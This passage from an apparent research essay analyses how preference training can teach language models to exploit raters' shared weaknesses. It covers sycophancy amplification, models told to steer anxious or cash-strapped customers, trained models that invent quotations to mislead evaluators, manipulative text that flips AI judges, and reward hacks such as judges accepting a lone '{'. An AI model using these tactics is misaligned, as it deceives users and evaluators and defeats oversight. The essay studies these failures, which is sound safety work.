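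Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models profiles of invented users. Placing the right user's profile just before the question raised the rate of misplaced agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while another user's profile barely changed it, so the models were responding at least partly to the profile's content. The increase with the right profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

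The closest match to a separate exploit for each rater is in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They set up 15 models as customer service assistants and secretly told each to promote an option it wouldn't normally recommend. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. Twelve models made more use of a customer's distress or money worries to push the option than of the matching neutral statement.

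The models' tactics varied with the customer's weakness. They usually offered anxious customers emotional relief and told those short of money that the cost was a saving or an investment. They often presented themselves as someone to rely on when a customer had nobody to talk to.

Two of the newer models in the test, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant tendency to exploit these weaknesses, and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than the neutral statement. The models were following instructions, and the experiment didn't involve ratings. But most of the models could already match a tactic to a weakness, so training on ratings might only need to reinforce that skill.

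None of these studies trained a policy on real users' ratings and then checked whether it exploited particular users. The simulations remain the most direct evidence that such training can teach a policy to target particular users.

Withholding information about users from the model would make targeting harder, but it would also make it less useful to people with unusual needs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) addresses the objection that detailed profiles make manipulation easier. It argues that serving everyone according to majority preferences is also a form of manipulation, and that safeguards, transparency and user control can manage the risks of personalization.

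It seems a stretch to call an answer manipulative because it suits the average rater, but such answers do harm minorities. Suppose 2% of users need very simple explanations and everyone else dislikes them just as strongly. A policy with no cue to who is asking won't give those explanations, because they lower average approval, just as an exploit that most raters dislike does. With a cue, it can give those users what they need.

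## Exploits that work on most raters at once

A policy has almost no cues about the anonymous annotators who judge it, so it has to write one response for whichever annotator sees it. The exploits that get the highest average reward are therefore those that work on nearly all annotators.

### Why training finds shared weaknesses

Suppose several tricks each raise the rating by 0.4 among the raters who fall for them, and nobody else minds. A trick that fools a share p of raters raises mean approval by 0.4p, so the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the trick's odds by e^(0.4p/τ). With τ at 0.05, the results are:

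| Raters fooled | Gain in mean approval | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 55 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 3,000 |

Doubling the share of raters that a trick fools squares the multiplier. Training can reward a trick that works on 1% of raters, but far less than one that works on all of them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about when training makes an unwanted kind of response more common. Their example is agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Let p now be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the mistake. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/τ) among the agreeing responses, where r is the score, and m₀ the same average among the rest. The ideal policy then changes the rate of agreement by

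p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/τ) over all responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For example, suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing responses score 0.1 more than corrections. With τ at 0.05, training raises the rate of agreement to 65%. If the starting model almost never agrees with mistakes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

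When τ is large, training moves the policy only slightly, and agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. With mean approval as the score, this difference is an average over raters. If half of them favor agreement by 0.1 and the other half penalize it by 0.1, the biases cancel and light training has no effect on agreement. Averaging leaves only the part of the bias that most raters share.

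Heavier training can reverse the effect of light training, because a few responses with very high scores start to dominate. Suppose every correction scores 0, while one agreeing response in ten is charming enough to score 0.2 and the other agreeing responses score −0.05. Agreeing responses score worse on average, and light training (τ = 1) makes them slightly rarer. With heavier training (τ = 0.05), the average of exp(score/τ) is 5.8 for agreeing responses (m₁) and 1 for corrections (m₀), so agreement rises from 20% to 59% of responses. Checking that raters prefer corrections on average would not have revealed this increase.

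Shapira and colleagues found that scores often favored agreement, and that this changed the policy's behavior in every configuration they tested. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps it from increasing. Developers can apply such a penalty only to weaknesses they already know about.

### Why adding raters stops helping

A developer might hope to fix this with a larger panel. How much that helps depends on the correlation r between raters' errors. Suppose every rater's error has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The value of a panel of n raters follows in three steps:

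1. The sum of the n errors has a variance made up of n terms equal to s² and n(n − 1) terms equal to r·s².
2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error, s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. The average of m independent raters has variance s²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent raters.

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it:

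| Correlation between errors | 5 raters count as | 25 raters count as | 100 raters count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

So even a weak correlation matters a lot in a large panel. For example, raters' scores can have a correlation of 0.2 because a fifth of the variance comes from a shared error, like the teachers' extra credit for neat handwriting. Averaging removes the other four fifths but leaves the shared error.

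It might seem that a large panel still helps, because it removes most of the error. It does improve the selection of responses, but it improves the selection of exploits at the same rate. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 candidate responses whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. Raters' errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.2, and everything follows a bell curve. The developer picks the response with the highest average rating. On average, the result is:

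| Panel | Quality of the chosen response, relative to the mean | Overrating due to the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | +2.3 points | 0.46 points |
| 100 raters | +2.9 points | 0.59 points |

The larger panel finds a better response, but raters in general also overrate that response more. The ratio of quality to shared error is 5 to 1 in both cases, and adding raters doesn't change it. In practice the ratio could be lower, since an effective exploit may produce a much larger error than a bell curve would predict. A correlation measured before training may also underestimate the correlation afterward, because training makes responses that trigger shared errors more common.

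Majority votes have the same limit. If each rater is right about 70% of responses and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five raters is right 84% of the time, and a vote of seven is right 87% of the time. If all of them instead misjudge the same 30% of responses, the majority is right 70% of the time however many raters vote.

### People judging against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem.

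For the story task, the researchers trained policies on two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

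35 freelancers experienced in close reading and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, and earned more when their verdicts were correct. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, and what share of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained models' answers.

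| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The last column is the best evidence here that evaluators share a weakness. A few gullible evaluators could have raised the averages, but they couldn't have made most of the other evaluators worse. In the story task, the reward models were also based on human judgments collected earlier and elsewhere, so the policy persuaded people other than those it had learned to persuade.

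The trained models relied on weaknesses that many people probably have. In the story task, they invented quotations and statistics, and they argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students depended more on their own simple tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's version. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being careless.

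These data also allow a rough estimate of r. The verdicts of different people on the same programs had a correlation of 0.63. This isn't the correlation between their errors, because people also agree when they are all right. The human verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with actual correctness, and a standard formula removes the agreement that correctness explains:

(0.63 − 0.49²)/(1 − 0.49²) = 0.51

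If that figure is about right, the average verdict of any number of such students is no more reliable than that of two independent ones. The figure comes from ten people and one task, and it assumes that each person's verdicts track correctness equally well, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the correlation can be.

### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story task in the code for these experiments. The code cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length before passing it to the policy, which left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward correct answers only by luck, and the policy could gain only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated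 the original training, their policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. They gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full story accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or the added reasoning also seems to matter.

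The critics did not repeat the other story experiment or the tests with human evaluators. The same problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the effect on programs.

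That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that shortening text is common in widely used training software and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do it. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The critique gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training would mislead people as much as this experiment did, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. But however the policy learned to persuade, its wrong answers fooled most of the people who read them. The repeated experiment also suggests that when the reward depends on information that lets a judge check the answer, being right may be the easiest way to win approval. A shared weakness is most dangerous when nobody on the panel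 can check, because adding more raters of the same kind won't remove it.

### User reactions and the GPT-4o update

Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on users' hearts, also tried a version with a third of the weight on them. Comparing the versions shows a pooled signal changing a policy step by step:

| Weight on hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness |
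|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | −16% |

Both versions trained with hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so a farewell predicts a heart even if it doesn't cause the user to leave one.

Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely as average to get a heart, about two more such replies per hundred would raise the number of hearts by about 2%, far less than the observed 28%. The policy's more cheerful tone is a likelier cause. Many users may well mildly prefer cheerful replies, but hearts are too rare to show that most users liked the new tone.

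The reward model in this case predicted user approval very well. Across ten earlier models that developers had not trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But it distinguished true replies from false ones poorly. A reward model that accurately predicts approval also reproduces the weaknesses that the approving users share, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

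The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had the same weakness in its training and testing, because both relied partly on people's approval. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. But if they liked agreeable answers for the same reasons as the people whose ratings had shaped the model, their approval added little independent evidence that the update was good.

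OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It had no test specifically for sycophancy before release, and it released the model because of users' reactions, despite expert testers' doubts. There were far fewer experts than users, but the experts judged by a different standard, so their errors were probably less correlated with the users' errors.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several changes that looked good separately might have combined to make it sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would change what each rating measures, which collecting more thumbs-up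 ratings would not do.

### Committees of AI judges

AI judges may still favor the same styles when a developer chooses models from different companies, though this is an easier way to seek diversity than recruiting different people. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers changed the style of answers while trying to keep the meaning the same, and measured which changes raised the scores. Better-scoring styles typically added one or two points on a nine-point scale, and style affected scores even on factual questions.

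All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. Other biases differed between judges. Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores. In a committee of these four, the opposing biases would partly cancel, but the bias toward longer answers would remain in full.

Answers that Yang and colleagues tuned to one judge often failed to get high scores from another, but this doesn't show that a committee would be safe. Some other answer might still fool all the judges, as with the image classifiers trained to have different weaknesses, and training a policy on the committee's average score would push it toward that answer.

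The success of tuned answers also depended on which judge they were tuned to and which judge scored them. Answers tuned to other judges worked poorly on Qwen3, but answers tuned to Qwen3 worked comparatively well on other judges. Yang and colleagues suggest that other models may have learned Qwen3's preferences by training on text it generated. If so, judges from different companies could have correlated errors because of their training data, and a developer choosing a committee might have no way to know.

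Committees offer some protection. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested how often manipulative text could change the verdict of an AI judge. The attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The success rate fell to about 27% against five-member committees of different models that decided by majority vote, and to 19.3% against seven-member ones.

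The usual argument for such committees is the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as members are added, provided that each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Under attack, Gemma-3-4B is right less than half the time. If seven judges were all as easy to fool as Gemma and erred independently, an attack would fool a majority of them 92% of the time, more often than it fools Gemma alone. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the differences between the members. Some of it probably came from adding judges that were harder to fool, since the proprietary models tested were less vulnerable than the open ones.

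The independence condition is doubtful too. Text that fooled one open model could fool another up to 62.6% of the time. Maloyan tested the committees on a set of attacks, whereas a policy in training would keep adapting to the committee's verdicts. The 19.3% is therefore probably optimistic for a committee that supplies training rewards. Even automatic checkers can have persistent errors, such as a test that always accepts a certain wrong program, and these raise the same difficulty for training.

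### Varied raters and general strategies

Recent reinforcement learning theory gives another reason to expect shared weaknesses to matter more as panels become more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some model traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as *reward-seeking*, in which the model reasons about what will earn reward and does that.

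*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, proposed a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

The framework is about training environments, and applying it to raters is an inference, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the raters belong to equally large groups, each with its own weakness, and a trick aimed at one group's weakness raises that group's ratings by 0.4. A trick aimed at a weakness all the groups share raises every group's ratings by 0.1, and a response has room for only one trick. With two groups, a trick aimed at one of them raises mean approval by 0.2, so it beats the shared trick. With ten groups, it raises mean approval by only 0.04, so the shared trick wins. Adding more kinds of rater reduces the gain from exploiting one group's weakness but not the gain from exploiting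 the shared one.

A strategy can work across raters without exploiting them. Better answers also please most raters, and varied panels should favor them too. But inferring what the current rater wants to hear works just as broadly. When raters' tastes differ widely, this strategy becomes more valuable relative to any fixed trick, so even a faint cue about the rater could be worth learning to use.

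## How variation among raters smooths the reward

Some exploits are brittle, meaning that they depend on an exact phrase or format and a small edit destroys them. Broader ones, such as a confident tone, survive almost any rewording. If different things fool different raters, and their weaknesses are scattered, this variation might filter out the brittle exploits, though it would leave the broad ones in place. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because they weaken every exploit equally, and real improvements too.

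### Random mistakes shrink every difference equally

Imagine raters who sometimes press the wrong button. Let r be the share of raters who mean to give a response a thumbs-up, and let q be the chance that a rater presses the opposite button by mistake. A thumbs-up can come from a rater who meant it and didn't slip, with probability (1 − q)r, or from one who meant a thumbs-down and slipped, with probability q(1 − r). Adding these gives the expected rating:

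q + (1 − 2q)r

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derive the same formula for automatic tests of computer programs when they reverse the test results at random.

The q at the front is the same for every response, so slips multiply every lead by 1 − 2q. With q at 25%, approval of 90% becomes 70% and approval of 60% becomes 55%, which cuts the lead from 30 points to 15. The better-liked response stays ahead if q is below one half.

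Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many ratings, because the standard error must also be half as large. In general, the number of ratings grows as 1/(1 − 2q)²:

| Flip rate (q) | Share of each lead that remains | Ratings needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

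*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) implies the same penalty. It studies a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for flipped labels, and proves that the method's error is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2q)√n), where q is the probability that a label is flipped and n is the number of comparisons.

These multiples apply when opinion on each response is fairly evenly split. If 95% of raters like one response and 90% like another, randomly flipping 25% of ratings raises the number of ratings needed about 12-fold. Raters mostly agree about such popular responses, so the flips add a lot of noise as well as halving the first response's lead.

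Under the KL penalty, halving every lead has the same effect as doubling τ. When τ is 0.05, a trick that raises mean approval by 0.4 would have its odds multiplied by 3,000 without the flips, but only by 55 with them. The flips weaken a real improvement worth 0.4 just as much, and a developer who halves τ to restore the improvement's odds also restores the trick's. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes another kind of randomness that weakens optimization, in which the method picks among candidate responses at random, favoring those with high scores, instead of always taking the top one. This limits how far the selection can exploit errors in the reward model, but it does not involve variation among raters.

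Flips distort pairwise comparisons a little more. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that flips bias the log-odds, which a Bradley-Terry model fits. At a flip rate of 25%, a response that wins 60% of comparisons drops to 55%, and its lead in score falls from 0.41 to 0.20. A response that wins 88% drops to 69%, and its lead falls from 2.0 to 0.8, so large leads shrink by more than half. But every response's average win rate changes by the same formula as before, so the Borda ranking doesn't change.

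### When the noise is uneven

A single flip rate for all responses is an idealization. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If the flip rate also depends on the response, noise can change the ranking. For example, if 40% of raters would approve a clear answer and the flip rate is 5%, its expected rating is 41%. If only 20% would approve a confusing answer but the flip rate is 45%, its expected rating is 47%, so the worse answer ranks higher. The policy can therefore earn more reward by confusing its raters, as it can when raters compare answers that are hard to judge.

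Some training methods also rescale the ratings. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several responses to each prompt. It gives each response an *advantage*, which is its rating minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Plesner and colleagues show that if a mistake reverses all the ratings in a group, the expected advantages are again multiplied by 1 − 2q. Independent mistakes don't follow this rule, because they also change the standard deviation. Plesner and colleagues add that clipping, which limits the size of each update, is a further complication.

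Independent mistakes reduce the advantage of an approved response more when approval is rare. In a group of eight responses, a lone approved response has an advantage of 2.47, while each of four approved responses has an advantage of 0.94. If each rating has an independent 25% chance of being flipped, these advantages fall to 0.95 and 0.49 on average. The lone response loses 62% of its advantage, and each of the four loses 48%.

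*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained policies to solve math problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. The policies learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group. Random flips would weaken such an exploit more than usual. They would do the same to a lone correct answer, because their effect depends on how rare the rewarded response is, not on whether it fooled the judge.

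Developers generally treat random variation as a drawback. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, describes running an AI judge at a low temperature, which makes its output less random, to keep its rewards steady.

### Raters with different triggers

Now suppose the raters make no random mistakes but fall for slightly different things. Picture the possible responses along a line, so that neighbors are nearly alike. Each rater gives an undeserved bonus to responses near a certain point θ, and a response at x gets

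h · e^(−(x − θ)²/(2w²))

Here h is the largest bonus, and w is the width of the bump. A brittle exploit has a small w, because moving slightly away from θ loses the bonus. The raters' values of θ follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation s. The average bonus follows in three steps:

1. Averaging over raters spreads the bump out according to the bell curve of θ. Mathematicians call this operation *convolution*.
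2. The convolution of two bell curves is a bell curve whose variance is the sum of theirs. The average bump therefore has a width of √(w² + s²).
3. Averaging moves the bonus around without changing the total area under the curve. Since the bump is wider by a factor of √(w² + s²)/w, its peak must be lower by the same factor.

The peak of the average bonus is therefore

h · w/√(w² + s²)

With s equal to 1, bumps of different widths keep very different shares of their height:

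| Width of each rater's bump | Share of the peak that remains | Width after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.2 |

Averaging over these raters favors broad exploits. If each rater's largest bonus is 0.4 and τ is 0.05, training on a single rater's approval would multiply the odds of either exploit by 3,000. Training on the average multiplies the odds by 2.2 for the narrowest exploit and by about 2,000 for the broadest. Random flips at 25% would multiply the odds of both by 55.

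The calculation is an illustration and does not measure people. Its results depend heavily on how many independent features trigger the bonus. With ten features instead of one, each share in the table is raised to the tenth power, so the broadest exploit keeps 59% of its peak and the narrowest keeps about a ten-billionth. With a hundred features, even the broadest keeps only 0.5%. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to how people judge text.

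Blurring also requires the raters' weak points to be in different places. If they all fall for the same exact phrase, s is 0 and the exploit keeps its full height, however narrow it is. For example, one AI judge that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of math problems, and a larger judge accepted it for 69%. Yet the exact string mattered, since acceptance of one string differed by as much as 67 percentage points from the average for its type. An exploit can therefore be very specific and still work on several judges.

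Averaging also flattens narrow peaks of real quality. An explanation pitched at one reader's level may be excellent for that reader and tedious or baffling for others. If readers' ideals differ, the average favors an answer that everyone finds tolerable. Averaging works best when raters agree about what is good but fall for different tricks, and worst when they share a weakness but disagree about quality, because it then removes the peaks that reflect real quality.

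### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

This blurring can give image classifiers a mathematical guarantee of robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an image, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and classify each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes this as a convolution of the classifier with a bell curve, the same operation that flattened the bumps in the raters' approval.

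Let p_A be the probability of the most common label among the noisy copies, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no alteration smaller than the *certified radius*

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a point. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With only two labels, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the proof goes as follows:

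1. An attacker who moves the image a distance δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap.
2. Many classifiers would give the top label to a share p_A of the old cloud. The one most vulnerable to this move has a straight boundary at right angles to it, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image.
3. For that classifier, the top label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ). This stays above one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the majority can't change for any other classifier either.

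When σ is 0.5, a label given to 84% of the noisy copies stays the same if the input moves a distance of less than about 0.5, and a label given to 99% stays the same up to 1.16. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger distance can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

The noise that provides the guarantee also lowers accuracy, because it hides details the classifier needs as well as an attacker's changes. On ImageNet photographs with noise of 0.25, ordinary accuracy was 67%, and 49% of images were certifiably correct up to a distance of 0.5. Increasing the noise to 1 made it possible to certify 12% of images up to a distance of 3, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

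Cohen and colleagues mention a later, more general result that applies to any smoothed score between 0 and 1, which could include mean approval. Suppose all raters were copies of one judge, each seeing the response shifted by a random amount with standard deviation s in every direction. If a response had 50% approval, no response within a distance s of it could have more than 84%, and none within 2s could have more than 98%. This limits how steeply approval can rise, but a policy that can move any distance can still reach a response that fools every rater.

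For free-form text, even the limit on how steeply the reward can change has no clear meaning without a measure of distance between texts. Counting changed words doesn't track changes in meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse what a sentence means and a good paraphrase may replace every word without altering it. The designers of a smoothed classifier also know the distribution of the noise, because they choose it and add it to every image. Nobody chose the differences between raters, and there is no reason to expect them to act like equal random shifts in every direction.

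*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that add noise internally and answer with a single draw instead of a majority vote, which is closer to using a randomly chosen rater. With Gaussian noise, the paper's bound on how far an attacker can shift the distribution of answers grows with the square of the change the attacker causes inside the network, divided by the noise variance. This guarantee, too, requires a limit on that change.

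### How smoothing can help an attacker

A smooth reward is also easier to optimize. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) examined defenses that make a classifier's loss rise and fall erratically as the image changes. Even an exact gradient is then a poor guide, because it describes only how the loss changes very close to the current image. Their attack adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average.

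Against one randomized defense on CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% in a 100-step attack. It also worked on a defense with no randomness, where accuracy fell from 48.2% to 30.7%. Smoothing therefore does something different from expectation over transformation, which averages over the defense's random draws at a single image. Against another randomized defense, the two methods worked much better together in a ten-step attack:

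| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 50.6% |
| Averaging over the defense's draws | 49.1% |
| Averaging over nearby images | 48.7% |
| Both | 34.8% |

Smoothing also helped an attack that saw only the classifier's output probabilities. The amount of noise mattered, because too little left the bumps in place and too much made the copies too unlike the original image to be informative.

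Differences among raters may smooth the reward for the policy. One rater's quirks could hide the general direction in which approval rises, but averaging over many raters would cancel the quirks and reveal that direction. If it leads to a weakness that most raters share, the differences among raters make that weakness easier for the policy to find.

Smoothing can also make brittle exploits easier to find. At a distance of 1 from a bump of width 0.1, a single rater's bonus is practically zero, so the policy has no usable slope to follow toward the bump. Averaging over raters with a spread of 1 raises the bonus at that distance to 6% of the original peak. This creates a slope the policy can follow, though the peak is only a tenth as high as before.

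How easily a policy finds an exploit can matter as much as how well the exploit works. To predict which exploit a policy would learn first, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the policy already produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs in which the policy learned an exploit, the first one always had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. The researchers had to teach the policies these exploits beforehand, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one. Many brittle exploits may therefore go undiscovered because the policy never tries them. Averaging could make some of them easier to find by spreading a small reward over nearby responses.

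### Evidence from training

No known study directly tests the filtering idea in preference training. Such a test would need two panels of raters with equally strong weaknesses, which differ from rater to rater in one panel and are shared in the other, and would compare which exploits survived training. Experiments with randomly flipped labels can't settle the question. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), though, 15% label noise lowered real reward for every training method, so there was no sign of a benefit.

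The closest evidence comes from a method that avoids sharp peaks without using different raters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that true quality changes only gradually between similar responses. If the reward jumps between two such responses, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The method subtracts a penalty from the training objective that grows with how steeply the expected reward changes as the policy's parameters change, which steers the policy towards flat regions.

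They tested it on grade-school math problems, with a small AI judge that knew the right answers and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems two sizes of policy actually solved:

| Training | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score alone | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| With a steepness penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

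Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, and the reward became steeper as they started doing this. This suggests that at least some of the exploits found in training sit on sharp peaks in the reward, and that avoiding those peaks can suppress them. But only one judge scored each policy, so the experiment doesn't show that differences between raters would have the same effect.

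Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. They also warn that the method could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong. They didn't see this happen, but a weakness most raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, could well create one.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, came closer to averaging over nearby responses. They found that reward models often changed their preferences after small edits that kept the meaning. Swapping the answer formats in math problems cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat comparisons, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but on altered versions it rose from 78.3% to 82.6%. On safety questions, its accuracy fell on both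 the ordinary and altered versions.

When Wu and colleagues used the smoothed model to choose or train on responses, an AI judge preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Smoothing over paraphrases thus seems to remove some useless sensitivity to wording. The smoothed model may be less accurate on the original comparisons because it also loses useful detail, though Wu and colleagues suspect that ordinary reward models score high there partly because of overfitting.

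*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a system for simulating human feedback, did vary the raters. It trained reward models on labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with different underlying models and instructions, then picked the best-scoring of many responses. When no labels were randomly flipped, picking from more responses kept improving the results for both the pool and a single AI judge, so there was no visible overoptimization for the pool's variety to prevent. The pool also judged the final responses, so any exploit that fooled most of its members would have counted as an improvement.

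## Random and systematic reward errors in training experiments

It is hard to test how rating errors affect training when nobody can say for certain which ratings are wrong. Math and programming problems avoid this difficulty because an answer key or a large set of tests shows whether a response is correct. Researchers can add errors to the reward, train a policy on it, and measure how often its responses are correct.

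### Automatic checkers in place of raters

These experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program called a verifier or checker gives each policy response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Training usually uses GRPO, without a reward model. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects.

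Much of this should carry over to human raters, because training uses only the reward, regardless of its source. But a checker usually accepts a correct solution every time, so an exploit must work very reliably to earn as much reward. A good answer to an open question may please only 70% of raters, so a less reliable exploit can earn more reward than the good answer. Most of the experiments also use a single checker, so they test random and persistent errors but not differences between raters.

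### When wrong answers die out and when they spread

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error this kind of training can tolerate. Their answer depends on one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A checker's true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For raters, J would be the mean approval of right answers minus the mean approval of wrong ones.

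Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, p changes as follows:

1. Right answers earn the true-positive rate on average, and wrong answers earn the false-positive rate. Right answers therefore lead by J.
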